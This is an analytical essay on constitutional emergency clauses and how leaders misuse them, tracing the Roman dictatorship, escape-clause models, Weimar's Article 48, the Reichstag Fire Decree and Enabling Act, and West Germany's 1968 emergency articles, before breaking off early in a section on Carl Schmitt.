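# Emergency powers and suspension clauses as ways to subvert an entrenched order

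## What emergency clauses are for and how they can be misused

An emergency clause is a rule that lets named actors suspend or exceed ordinary legal limits during a crisis. Most written constitutions and many treaties contain one. A typical clause allows a government to detain people without trial, or a president to rule by decree, until the danger has passed. A leader can also use these powers to escape the constitution's limits permanently, with a claim to legality that an open coup lacks. The best-known case is the Nazi rise to power in Germany, which the emergency powers in Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution made easier. People drafting laws on artificial intelligence, or proposals for a lasting international agreement on it, also have to decide whether to include such a clause and on what terms.

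Emergency clauses matter most where the other rules are hard to change. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote. People entrench a rule when they expect that they or their successors will be tempted to break it. *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann 2003) uses monetary policy as an example. A government that controls the money supply has a reason to expand it before an election, because this temporarily stimulates the economy. Unions and firms expect this and write higher inflation into wage contracts, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Parties that expect to lose power some day are better off if an independent central bank prevents all of them from manipulating the money supply. Constitutions protect the opposition for a similar reason, since today's majority gives up some power in exchange for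 safety when it becomes the minority.

A rigid rule also binds in situations that nobody foresaw. In Lohmann's example, inflation of exactly two percent is a poor target during a bank run or a war. The government would like to let the central bank depart from the target when circumstances justify it. But no one can list those circumstances in advance, and wording loose enough to cover them all would also let the bank do so to help the government in an election year. Framers of constitutions face the same problem with higher stakes. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) sets out the traditional argument that framers cannot know what threats the state will face, so any limit they place on emergency powers may take away a tool the government turns out to need.

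### The parts of an emergency clause

Every emergency clause raises seven questions, which its text may settle or leave to practice. What fact or finding must exist before anyone can use the clause (the trigger)? Who declares the emergency, and what may they suspend? How long does the emergency last, who can renew it, and who can end it? Who reviews what the government did afterwards?

Existing constitutions answer these questions very differently, as Ackerman's examples show. The United States Constitution permits the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention, only in cases of rebellion or invasion and only when public safety requires it. Article 16 of the French Constitution covers a wider range of emergencies. It requires a serious and immediate threat to the nation or its institutions, together with an interruption in the normal working of government.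 When the French drafted it, a working group at the Ministry of Justice thought that a general strike might qualify. The president alone decides whether the conditions hold and when the emergency ends, and he can take any measure while it lasts. Charles de Gaulle, the only president to have used Article 16 by the time Ackerman wrote, invoked it in 1961 against an attempted military insurrection in Algeria and kept it in force for months after the insurrection had failed.

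After the experience of Weimar, German drafters tightly limited what a government may suspend. Even in a state of defence, the Basic Law allows only small restrictions on fundamental rights, such as detention for up to four days without a judicial hearing, and it forbids any interference with the Constitutional Court. In Israel, parliament declares the emergency in most circumstances. A declaration can last no more than a year, but a simple majority can renew it any number of times, and Ackerman noted in 2004 that the country had been in an official state of emergency since its creation. How much a time limit constrains a government therefore depends on who can renew the emergency and by what vote.

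Review of emergency measures tends to come late. The US Supreme Court upheld the wartime measures against Japanese Americans in 1944, and in 1988 Congress voted to compensate the people who had been detained.

### The Roman dictatorship

The oldest well-documented emergency office is the dictatorship of the Roman Republic. Two consuls, elected each year, headed the Republic, and each could veto the other. This made a new king unlikely but deadlock possible. In a crisis the Senate could advise the consuls to appoint a dictator, who outranked every other magistrate for one stated task. The task was usually to fight a war, but sometimes it was only to hold elections while the consuls were away on campaign. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, counts about 70 men who held the office for about 85 terms between 501 and 202 BC.

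In the traditional account, which Ackerman follows, two firm rules kept the Roman dictatorship safe. A consul could name anyone except himself as dictator, so he had good reason to resist an appointment unless Rome really needed one. The dictator served for six months at most, with no renewal, and according to Ackerman, no dictator broke this rule.

The legal theorist Lukas van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, says Ackerman is wrong about this. Relying on the legal historian Marc de Wilde, he reports that six of the 94 recorded dictators seem to have stayed well beyond six months, and that no surviving source mentions a controversy about it. Later writers, including Rousseau and the nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, did much to turn the six months into a rigid rule. Mommsen wanted to present Roman public law as a closed system. The Romans seem to have cared instead that a dictator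 should go once he had done the job. They enforced this mainly through custom and through *fides*, the good faith a magistrate owed the public, which was a religious and moral duty as much as a legal one.

In Devereaux's account, the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher, angry that the Senate had told him to appoint a dictator after his failures in command, named his freedman Claudius Glicia. The appointment was valid, and Glicia's name went into the official lists, but custom still forced him to step down. Custom also rewarded leaving early. Cincinnatus gave up the dictatorship after fifteen days in 458 BC, and a politician who solved the crisis quickly and resigned publicly gained more reputation than he could have by staying.

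Devereaux puts more weight on the limits to a dictator's power. The other magistrates remained in office. A dictator could propose laws, but an assembly had to pass them. The tribunes, whose job was to protect the common people, stayed outside his authority, and his soldiers were citizens he would command for only a few months. Van den Berge describes a stronger office, whose decisions no other magistrate could veto, and cites research on seven dictators whose laws significantly changed the structure of government. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on the formal checks, but they agree that no dictator in the first three centuries used the post to seize the state. On either account, a modern drafter who copied only the six-month term would leave out most of what made the office safe.

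After 202 BC the Romans stopped appointing dictators for about 120 years. In 82 BC the general Lucius Cornelius Sulla took Rome with his army. One consul was dead and the other had fled, so the Senate chose an *interrex*, a caretaker whose only job was to hold new elections. Sulla made him propose a law instead, and the assembly passed it while Sulla's men were killing his opponents. The law named Sulla dictator "for reforming the constitution of the Republic", a task no earlier dictator had been given. He could now make laws alone and expel senators, the tribunes could not obstruct him, and his term had no end date. Sulla eventually resigned, but Julius Caesar also became dictator through a special law in 49 BC. He had his dictatorship renewed until February 44 BC, when he became dictator for life. Conspirators killed him on March 15. Mark Antony then carried a law that abolished the office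 and set the death penalty for anyone who accepted it.

Sulla and Caesar took power by marching on Rome with armies that years of continuous service had made loyal to them personally. They then used the old title of dictator to make their conquests look lawful. To do so, they had to change nearly every part of the clause at once: who appointed the dictator, for what task, with which powers, for how long, and who could stop him. Devereaux concludes that the damage came from the loss of short commands and of compromise among the elite, and that the office itself was a minor factor.

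### The cost of invoking a clause

A Roman who abused the dictatorship could expect to face consequences soon, because within months he would be an ordinary citizen among people he had wronged. Economists and political scientists have built formal models around this idea. In these models, nobody needs to verify whether a crisis is real, because invoking the clause carries a penalty that a leader would accept only in a real crisis.

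Lohmann published such a model for central banks in 1992. *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002) summarises it as follows. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, and keeps the right to override him but incurs a penalty if it does. In normal times the penalty outweighs the benefit of overriding, so the banker keeps inflation low. When a very large shock hits, the government would override him if he did not change his policy. He knows this, so he gives way just enough to make the government indifferent between accepting his policy and overriding him. The government therefore gets flexibility in a crisis without ever incurring the penalty.

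Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, apply the idea to trade agreements with escape clauses. In each period a government faces unpredictable pressure from domestic firms for protection. Call its gain from breaking the agreement in that period B, and the cost of using the escape clause k. There is also a threshold K, the cost at which a government would be indifferent between paying to use the clause and leaving the agreement for good. The government then behaves like this:

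- if B is below k, it complies;
- if B is at or above k, and k is no higher than K, it uses the clause, pays, and goes back to complying in the next period;
- if B and k are both above K, it abandons the agreement.

So if k is very low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If k is above K, the clause has no effect, and a large enough shock eventually ends the agreement. Trade practice fits the first of these claims. Governments invoked the burdensome general escape clause of the world trade rules 150 times between 1950 and 1994, and the less burdensome anti-dumping clause over two thousand times from 1970 on.

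Let c be what a leader loses by invoking the emergency clause. Leaders will invoke it only in true emergencies if the gain from doing so is above c in a true emergency and below c in a false one. This condition is useful because leaders usually know more than anyone else about how serious a crisis is. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study the same problem in trade, where each government has private information about the pressure it is under.

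Suppose, hypothetically, that a leader gains 20 from declaring a false emergency and 100 from declaring a true one, and that either declaration carries a penalty of 50. A false declaration leaves him 30 worse off and a true one 50 better off, so he has reason to declare only true emergencies. Any penalty between 20 and 100 would have the same effect. At 10 he would declare emergencies all the time, and at 120 he would not declare one even when the country needed it.

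Now suppose that the emergency powers can make his rule permanent. False use is then worth 500 to him and true use 600. The penalty for abuse is 600, but it is prosecution or disgrace, so it falls only on a ruler who later loses office. His expected penalty is therefore 600 multiplied by his chance of losing office.

| Illustration | Gain, false use | Gain, true use | Expected cost | When he invokes the clause |
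|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clause, fixed cost | 20 | 100 | 50 | true emergencies only |
| Permanent power, 90% chance of losing office | 500 | 600 | 540 | true emergencies only |
| Permanent power, 10% chance of losing office | 500 | 600 | 60 | whenever he likes |

The clause still works if the incumbent has a 90% chance of losing office. But the emergency can cut that chance to 10% if it allows him to postpone the election or jail the opposition's candidates. The expected penalty then drops to 60, which is too small to deter him.

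A harsher penalty does not solve this problem. To deter false use at a 10% chance of losing office, the penalty would have to exceed 5,000. But a ruler who still faced a 90% chance would then expect to lose more than 4,500 by invoking the clause, so he would not invoke it even in a true emergency, when doing so is worth 600 to him. The harsher penalty also gives him a stronger motive to stay in office, because cutting the chance of losing it from 90% to 10% reduces his expected penalty by 480 when the penalty is 600 and by 4,000 when it is 5,000.

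This is the difference between an ordinary escape clause and one that can alter the rules of succession, which determine who holds power next and how. A country that uses a trade escape clause meets the same partners in the next period, and they are just as able to retaliate. Lohmann argues that the penalty for breaking a commitment always comes from an audience that can punish, and that voters can impose the heaviest penalty because they can remove a government. Emergency powers over elections, courts or the press give a government power over that audience. In these terms, the customary Roman dictator had a close to 100% chance of losing office, but Sulla's law, with no end date and no tribunes to obstruct him, let Sulla decide whether to leave office.

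Even where succession is safe, the clauses these models assume are hard to draft. Mihov and Sibert object that Lohmann's result requires the government to set precisely how difficult it is to override the central bank, and that no one can define the triggers of real escape clauses exactly. British law, for instance, lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". People will disagree about what is extreme, and an opportunistic government can step in when conditions are merely bad.

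### Crises without a clause

One response is to have no emergency clause at all. Ackerman rejects this option but states the argument for it fairly, summing it up as "If you build it, they will come". The worry is that once the clause exists, officials will use it in middling crises, and emergency talk will become a normal part of government.

Leaders who face a real crisis without a lawful way to act may act anyway. Similarly, in Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government that finds the escape clause too burdensome abandons the agreement. Rome may offer a historical example. In *Dictatorship*, the German jurist Carl Schmitt (1926) describes how, from 133 BC, when the old dictatorship had long been out of use, the Senate began passing an "ultimate decree" that entrusted the consuls with the safety of the state. The consuls considered themselves free to proceed without legal limits against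 citizens they labelled enemies of the existing order. They had no fixed task and no customary term. The case suggests that a state without a regulated emergency office can end up with an unregulated one, but it does not prove that the loss of the dictatorship caused the decrees. Some seventy years separate the two, and most dictators had fought foreign wars.

Abraham Lincoln gave the classic defence of breaking one law to save the rest when he justified his suspension of habeas corpus to Congress in July 1861, during the Civil War. He asked whether "all the laws, but one" should go unexecuted to keep that one intact. The law professors Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet generalise this argument, suggesting that officials in an extreme crisis may do better to break the law openly than to stretch it. The courts then create no precedent that outlives the crisis, and the officials face legal liability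 unless the public ratifies what they did. Ackerman replies that officials who have made a virtue of lawlessness during a panic have every reason to prolong the panic. Van den Berge also rejects acting outside the law, but he thinks that formal limits cannot fit every calamity and that principles of justice must restrain the government where the written rules are inadequate.

Ackerman's worry seems the most serious, given how much Gross and Tushnet's proposal relies on judgement after the fact. An official who breaks the law and then submits to the public's verdict is like the ruler in the illustration, in that the prospect of that verdict restrains him only while he can still lose office.

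## Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution, 1919 to 1933

Article 48 of Germany's first democratic constitution let the president take emergency measures on his own judgment, and a simple majority of the Reichstag, the national parliament, could revoke them. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article more than a hundred times during revolts and hyperinflation, and the republic survived. From 1930, his successor, Paul von Hindenburg, used it to let chancellors govern without a parliamentary majority. In February 1933, at the request of Adolf Hitler's cabinet, he used it to suspend basic rights, which Germans did not regain until 1945.

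### The text and its checks

Constitute Project's *Germany (Prussia) 1919 Historical* gives the five paragraphs of Article 48 in English. The first let the president use the army against a German state that failed to carry out its duties under national law. The second contained the general emergency power. If public safety was "seriously disturbed or threatened", the president could take whatever measures were necessary to restore it and temporarily suspend seven fundamental rights. The third required him to inform the Reichstag immediately and revoke the measures if it demanded that he do so. The fourth let state governments take similar measures in their own territory when delay was dangerous, but the president or the Reichstag could have those measures revoked. The fifth left the details to a later statute.

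The seven rights the president could suspend, as listed in German History in Documents and Images' *The Weimar Constitution (August 11, 1919)*, were personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the secrecy of letters and telephone calls, free expression, assembly, association and property. An opposition party needs nearly all of them to fight an election. The guarantee of personal liberty also required the authorities to tell a prisoner by the next day who had ordered the arrest and why. Once the president suspended that guarantee, the police no longer had to do this.

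The National Assembly made the clause broad deliberately. Before 1919 Germany had relied on an 1851 Prussian state-of-siege law, which required a formal proclamation and handed executive power to military commanders. According to *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung* (Raithel and Strenge, 2000), the Assembly found this too rigid. Under an earlier draft of the clause, the president would intervene "with the aid of the armed forces". In July 1919 four parties moved to add the words "if necessary". With that change the president could also work through civilian officials and issue measures that amounted to legislation. The Assembly had chosen not to give the government a separate power to legislate by emergency decree, but Article 48 soon served as one.

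One of three checks on the president was that the chancellor or a minister had to countersign every decree and so took responsibility for it. But the president appointed and dismissed the chancellor, so this requirement restrained him only while the chancellor depended on the Reichstag to stay in office.

The second check, the promised statute, was never enacted. The government ordered a draft in June 1919, but nothing resulted. The Justice Ministry instead wrote a model decree that summer, and officials assembled later decrees from its parts. Raithel and Strenge report that renewed efforts in the mid-1920s failed partly because Hindenburg resisted any limit on his powers. As a result, no rule fixed how long a suspension of rights could last or what remedy a detained person had.

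The remaining check was the Reichstag's power to revoke emergency measures, which Article 25 greatly weakened by letting the president dissolve the Reichstag. An election had to follow within sixty days, and the new Reichstag had to meet within thirty days of the election, so for up to ninety days there was no parliament to revoke a measure. A committee of the old Reichstag stayed in office to protect its rights, but it could only investigate. The president could dissolve the Reichstag only once on the same ground, but this limit gave little protection because he stated the ground himself.

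A decree also stayed in force until somebody with the power to end it did so. A majority that revoked a decree risked losing its seats, and the president could reissue the decree as soon as the members had gone home.

### Ebert's decrees, 1919 to 1924

Ebert, a Social Democrat, mostly used the power against armed uprisings, at first locally. Leipzig spent almost a year under successive states of siege. The measures could be brutal. During the fighting in the Ruhr in March and April 1920, military courts passed 205 death sentences and carried out 50.

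In early 1920 the army refused to defend the republic against the Kapp Putsch, a right-wing coup attempt. In response, the chancellor, ministers and generals agreed on 6 April, with Ebert's approval, that civilian authorities would keep executive power in future emergencies and call on soldiers only to support the police (Stibbe 2024, *From the Wartime State of Siege to Weimar's Early Years*). After nationalists murdered Foreign Minister Walther Rathenau in June 1922, Ebert issued two emergency decrees to protect the republic, and within weeks the Reichstag replaced them with an ordinary statute.

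Totals for Ebert's decrees vary with what historians count. Stibbe gives fifty for 1919, including those under a provisional law that preceded the constitution, and seventy more for 1920 to 1923. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, counts 136 for the same five years. The two historians probably differ on what counts as a separate decree, since some decrees only amended or lifted earlier ones. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, in *Article 48*, reports 63 uses in 1923 and 1924 alone, but this figure overlaps with the others and cannot be added to them. Counts of full states of emergency are much lower. Raithel and Strenge list fourteen national decrees up to 1921 that both suspended rights and transferred executive power.

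The first economic decree under Article 48, issued in October 1922, targeted speculation in foreign currencies. By late September 1923, money was losing value by the hour, the government had just given up passive resistance to the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, and Bavaria had declared its own emergency and installed an ultra-conservative commissioner. Ebert responded on 26 September by declaring a military state of emergency, the only nationwide one before 1933.

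That autumn the army marched into Saxony and Thuringia and deposed left-wing governments that included Communists. It left Bavaria's right-wing government in place, and the Social Democrats quit the national cabinet in protest. In November Ebert gave executive power to Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army. Members of Seeckt's circle had earlier hoped to build a military dictatorship on Article 48, and Seeckt told the Prussian interior minister, Carl Severing, that soldiers would not fire on soldiers. But Seeckt asked for the emergency to end, and Ebert lifted it in February 1924. This had been the hardest test of the clause so far, and Ebert's restraint would have been of little use if Seeckt had wanted to keep the power.

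### Enabling acts

Much of the economic rescue of 1923 rested on enabling acts rather than Article 48. An enabling act was a statute by which the Reichstag lent some of its legislative power to the cabinet. The Reichstag had first lent power this way in August 1914, when it let the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German princes and city-states, issue economic measures for the duration of the war. The Bundesrat had issued about 250 decrees by the end of 1915, and the Reichstag hardly ever used its right to have one withdrawn.

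*Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD* (2014), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), lists twelve enabling acts between 1914 and 1933, eight of them from 1919 to 1923. Morsey counts six for those five years. The two most far-reaching acts came at the height of the inflation, and both needed a two-thirds majority because they affected the constitution.

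The enabling act of 13 October 1923 allowed the cabinet to depart from basic rights in economic matters but left working hours and social insurance to parliament. It was to lapse on 31 March 1924, or earlier if the government or its party composition changed. It therefore ended in early November, when the Social Democrats left the cabinet. In those three weeks the cabinet had issued 45 decrees, including one that set up the bank that issued the new currency.

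The second act ran from 8 December 1923 to 15 February 1924. It forbade any departure from the constitution and required the cabinet to consult a committee of fifteen Reichstag members before issuing a decree. The cabinet issued 68 decrees under it, one of which set aside the eight-hour day. The Social Democrats were in opposition by then and could have blocked the act. Stibbe argues that they voted for it because they preferred a grant of power that parliament could revoke to rule by the president and the army. Eduard Bernstein, a veteran of the party, said that the alternative was a dissolution and weeks of government under Article 48.

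### Government by decree, 1930 to 1932

From 1925 to 1930 the presidents hardly used Article 48 except to lift older decrees. The last government with a reliable majority, a broad coalition under the Social Democrat Hermann Müller, broke up in March 1930 over unemployment insurance. Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party as chancellor. Brüning meant to balance the budget through spending cuts and taxes but had no majority for them.

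In July the Reichstag voted down Brüning's finance bill. He made no serious attempt to negotiate, and Hindenburg put the measures into force under Article 48. For the first time a bill that parliament had rejected became law by decree. On 18 July the Reichstag revoked the decree by 236 votes to 221, as the constitution allowed. Hindenburg dissolved parliament the same day. On 26 July, with no parliament to object, he issued an expanded version of the decree.

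The election on 14 September raised the Nazis from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats, who had voted to revoke the July decree, now feared that another election would strengthen Hitler further, so they voted against motions to revoke Brüning's decrees. This kept him in office without their joining his government. Hindenburg did not have to dissolve the Reichstag again because the threat of dissolution was now enough.

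| Year | Days on which the Reichstag sat | Statutes passed | Decrees under Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

By 1932 the president was issuing twelve decrees for every statute. This ratio understates the change, because some decrees were very long and regulated taxes, wages and public order all at once. Article 48 required a serious threat to public safety, but governments now treated the lack of a majority for the budget as such a threat.

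Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, had even less support. On 12 September 1932 the Reichstag voted by 512 to 42 to revoke his latest decrees and declare no confidence in him. Papen had already placed Hindenburg's dissolution order on the table, but Hermann Göring, the Nazi president of the Reichstag, ignored it until the vote was over. The government treated the vote as void. Hindenburg's order justified the dissolution by citing the danger that the Reichstag would demand the revocation of an emergency decree, which Article 48 entitled it to do.

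### The removal of the Prussian government

Prussia had about three-fifths of Germany's population and the country's largest police force. Its governing coalition, led by the Social Democrat Otto Braun, lost its majority in April 1932 but stayed on as a caretaker because the new state parliament could not agree on a successor. On 17 July a Nazi march through Altona, a Prussian town next to Hamburg, led to street fighting that killed eighteen people.

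Three days later Hindenburg signed a decree that made Papen commissioner for Prussia, relying on both the first and second paragraphs of Article 48. Papen removed Braun and Severing, and a further decree put Berlin and the surrounding province under military emergency rule. The Prussian ministers decided against armed resistance and sued instead.

The State Court, which heard disputes between the national government and the states, ruled on *Prussia v. Reich* on 25 October 1932. Carl Schmitt helped argue the national government's case. The court held that Prussia had not failed in its duties, so the first paragraph of Article 48 did not apply. But it accepted that public order was in serious danger, so the second paragraph allowed the president to transfer the Prussian ministers' powers temporarily to a commissioner. He could not remove the ministers from office or take away their right to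 represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states.

Braun won part of the case but did not regain power. Papen's commissioners kept the police and the administration, which they had by then controlled for three months. The court examined whether the conditions for each paragraph of Article 48 were met, and it rejected one of the government's two grounds. But its remedy was weak, because a supposedly temporary commissioner can do most of what he wants before anyone decides that the emergency is over.

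When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the national government already controlled the Prussian police. Göring took over the Prussian Interior Ministry as commissioner, and in February he turned the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force, into auxiliary police. A new decree on 6 February gave the commissioners the rights that the State Court had reserved for Braun's ministers.

### The Reichstag Fire Decree

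Hindenburg had dissolved the Reichstag again at Hitler's request, and an election was due on 5 March. On the night of 27 February a fire gutted the parliament building. The cabinet blamed a Communist conspiracy, and the next day Hindenburg signed the Decree for the Protection of People and State, which cited the second paragraph of Article 48.

Its first section suspended all seven rights "until further notice". The second allowed the national government to take over the powers of any state that did not take the measures needed to restore order. The cabinet itself decided whether a state had failed to do so, so it did not need a separate presidential decree for each takeover, as Papen had in July. Other sections set penalties for disobeying orders and introduced the death penalty for several crimes, including arson and high treason.

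Raithel and Strenge find that much of the Reichstag Fire Decree's text was taken from earlier decrees. The section on rights repeated wording from the model decree of 1919, and Ebert's decrees had usually suspended rights "until further notice" too. In the cabinet, the Nazi interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, cited the Berlin emergency decree of July 1932 as a model. The familiar form helped the decree look lawful. Some historians, above all Hans Mommsen, conclude that conservative politicians had created the legal instruments that Hitler used. Others, following Karl Dietrich Bracher, stress the decree's new features. Raithel and Strenge accept the continuity of form but see a clear break in the decree's purpose and in how the government applied it.

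The stated purpose of the Reichstag Fire Decree was defence against Communist violence. Within days the Prussian Interior Ministry extended it to anyone who worked with Communists or supported their aims even indirectly, and officials later used it against church groups and opponents of vaccination. Police and SA men held people in "protective custody" without trial. Newspapers could no longer appeal against a ban. The Nazis also used SA pressure on the streets and the decree's second section to take over the states they did not yet govern.

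Ebert's decrees had used nearly the same words as the Reichstag Fire Decree, so a better-drafted limit on duration or purpose might have made abuse harder to disguise. It is less clear that such a limit would have stopped the abuse, because by March 1933 the officials who would have had to enforce it answered to Hitler and Göring, and Hindenburg did not use his own power to revoke the decree.

### The Enabling Act

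The election gave the Nazis and their partners, the German National People's Party, a narrow majority. Hitler then asked the Reichstag for an enabling act, which it passed on 23 March 1933. Schneider (1953) explains in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* that the act allowed the cabinet to make laws for four years without parliament or the Reichsrat. These laws could depart from the constitution.

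The Enabling Act was legally separate from Article 48, though popular summaries often conflate the two. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, for instance, describes Hitler as relying on the precedent of Article 48 to pass the act. The president issued the fire decree under Article 48, and in theory the Reichstag could still revoke it. The Enabling Act was a constitutional amendment under Article 76, after which the cabinet no longer needed the president's emergency power or had to fear revocation. Morsey quotes Joseph Goebbels, who wrote in his diary the next day that the Nazis were now masters of Germany under the constitution too.

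The fire decree shaped the vote. Article 76 required two-thirds of the members to be present and two-thirds of those present to agree. The two governing parties had won 340 of the 647 seats, so in a full house they would have needed 92 votes from other parties to reach 432. The Centre Party and its Bavarian sister party had exactly 92 seats between them. The 81 Communists and 120 Social Democrats would vote against the bill, so the Centre Party could have defeated it by joining them.

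But not all members were present. According to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the Nazis had annulled the Communists' seats and arrested many of their deputies. Twenty-six Social Democrats were also missing. Some were under arrest, and one was in hospital after SA and SS men beat him. Of the 538 members who voted, 444 supported the act, and all 94 who opposed it were Social Democrats. A two-thirds majority therefore required 359 votes, only 19 more than the governing parties' seats. Even if the Centre Party's 73 members had all voted no, the act would have passed with about 371 votes.

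Opponents' one other way to block it was to stay away. If both the Social Democrats and the Centre Party had done so, about 371 members would have been present, short of the 432 that Article 76 required. The Reichstag prevented this the same day by changing its rules of procedure to count members absent without an excuse as present.

The arrests alone did not decide the result. If every Communist and Social Democrat had been present and voted no, and everyone else had voted as they did, the 444 yes votes out of 645 would still have been just over two-thirds. The Centre Party and the small liberal parties chose to vote yes, with SA men in and around the building and at a point when the Centre Party could no longer stop the act by itself.

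The Reichsrat also had to approve the amendment. Because the Prussian government had been removed, Hitler's commissioners cast the votes that the State Court had reserved for Braun's ministers.

On paper, the Enabling Act was to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government replaced the one in office. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages see the expiry date as a way of making the act look like those of the 1920s. When Alfred Hugenberg, the leader of the German National People's Party, left the cabinet in June 1933, one could have argued that the government had been replaced and the act had lapsed, much as the act of October 1923 had lapsed when the Social Democrats left. But by then no one was in a position to press that argument. A Reichstag with only Nazi members and their guests renewed the act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943.

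### How much Article 48 explains

Many accounts treat Article 48 as the flaw that destroyed the republic. The main objection is that the Reichstag had already stopped doing its job. The parties brought down Müller's government themselves, and the majority that revoked the decree of July 1930 consisted of Social Democrats, Communists, Nazis and right-wing nationalists, who could never have formed a government together. After the election of July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats, so no democratic majority was possible. On this view, the government needed decrees because a budget had to be passed and the parties had not formed a majority to pass one.

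The objection is strong for 1932 but weaker for 1930. In July 1930 the Social Democrats were still the largest party, and Brüning could have sought a compromise with them. But negotiation would have won him only part of his programme, while Article 48 offered him all of it by decree. It also allowed the parties to avoid voting for unpopular cuts and let the president take the blame. When Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag to protect the decree, the resulting election made a majority much harder to find. The first attempt at rule by decree therefore helped cause the paralysis that later seemed to justify the practice.

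Hitler's appointment did not depend on Article 48, since the president could name any chancellor he liked. But the national government had used the article to take control of the Prussian police six months before the appointment, and the president used it to issue the Reichstag fire decree four weeks after. Without the article, the Nazis might still have crushed the opposition by force, but they would have faced a Prussian police under Social Democratic control and could not have relied on civil servants' belief that the orders were lawful. It seems fair to conclude, as the Holocaust Memorial Museum does, that the article badly weakened the republic but was not the only cause of its fall.

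Stibbe makes a narrower case against emergency powers that bypass parliament. He defends the enabling acts of 1923 as a way for elected parties to keep control of a crisis, and thinks historians have paid too much attention to Schmitt's idea of a strong man above the constitution. He argues that delegating power temporarily can strengthen parliament. He sees more danger in an emergency that the executive can begin without parliament's consent or prolong by dissolving parliament, both of which Articles 48 and 25 together allowed.

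The Swedish political theorist Herbert Tingsten warned in 1930 that enabling acts could outgrow their purpose and permanently move the power to make laws from parliament to the government. The act of 1933 seems to confirm his warning, since it too passed by a two-thirds vote in parliament and had an expiry date. Stibbe concedes that parliamentary control is not a sufficient safeguard, but his case for the acts of 1923 holds up because of their particular terms. The act of December 1923 lasted ten weeks, left the constitution untouched and kept a parliamentary committee informed. The members who passed it could vote freely and expected to be able to repeal it.

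### West Germany's emergency articles

The West German constitution of 1949, the Basic Law, contained no general emergency clause. Its drafters tried to prevent the deadlock that had made decrees attractive. The Bundestag, the new parliament, can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, so parties that agree only in opposing a government cannot bring it down. The president lost most of his power to dissolve parliament. An amendment must expressly change the constitution's text, and a statute that lets the government issue regulations must define their content, purpose and scope. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note that these rules exclude enabling acts of the old kind.

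Article 81 of the Basic Law addresses Brüning's problem. If a chancellor has lost a vote of confidence and the Bundestag is not dissolved, the government can pass bills that the Bundestag has rejected, provided that the Bundesrat, the new chamber of the states, consents. The government can use this power for six months, and only once under the same chancellor. It cannot use the power to amend or suspend the Basic Law.

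The Western Allies kept certain emergency powers for themselves, to protect their troops, until the Germans had made arrangements of their own. A coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats did so on 30 May 1968, with a constitutional amendment that met large protests. Its central provisions deal with a state of defence, meaning an armed attack on the country or the immediate threat of one. Besides the narrow limits on rights that Ackerman describes, they differ from Article 48 in who decides:

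- The Bundestag declares a state of defence, with the consent of the Bundesrat and by two-thirds of the votes cast. If the Bundestag cannot meet, a standing committee of members from both chambers acts for it.
- A simple majority in the Bundestag can end it at any time, again with the Bundesrat's consent.
- Nobody can dissolve the Bundestag while it lasts, and the committee cannot amend the Basic Law.

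An emergency is therefore harder to start than to end, and the government cannot dissolve the body that can end it. If the Weimar Constitution had contained this ban, Hindenburg could not have saved the decree of July 1930 by dissolving the Reichstag.

The rules still depend on a parliament whose members are free to attend and vote. A ruling party with two-thirds of the Bundestag and a majority in the Bundesrat could declare a state of defence without the opposition and keep it in force as long as the party stayed united. Stibbe places the 1968 articles in the tradition of the 1923 acts, while the legal historian Michael Frehse puts more weight on their differences. West Germany never declared a state of defence before reunification in 1990, so the new rules were not tested in such a crisis.

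## Carl Schmitt's theory of the exception and the replies to it

The West German articles of 1968 are based on the idea that a constitution can settle in advance who declares an emergency and who ends it. Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), who had helped argue the national government's case against Prussia, is the best-known critic of that idea. He held that no rule can govern an extreme crisis, and that whoever decides that such a crisis exists holds the highest power in the state. If he was right, the time limits and votes in an emergency clause will fail in an extreme crisis, when they are most needed.

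Schmitt supported the Nazi dictatorship and joined the party in 1933. Lars Vinx, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, describes how Schmitt defended Hitler's killings of political opponents without trial and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. Academic rivals drove him from his position of power in 1936, and he remained unrepentant after the war. Some scholars attribute his conduct to ambition. Others argue that his hostility to liberalism and to Jews had already disposed him to support the regime, and Vinx considers their case strong. Schmitt's record is a good reason to check what his arguments would permit, though it does not refute them.

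### Two kinds of dictatorship

From 1915 until July 1919, Schmitt worked for the army in Munich, in an office that administered martial law. The office was still administering it when radicals proclaimed a soviet republic there. His book *Dictatorship*, first published in 1921, distinguished two things that are both called dictatorship.

A commissarial dictator acts on a commission from a body that the existing constitution set up. He may set aside parts of the constitution to deal with a particular danger, but the constitution stays valid and his authority ends with the task. Schmitt's example of this reasoning is Lincoln's defence of suspending part of the law to save the rest.

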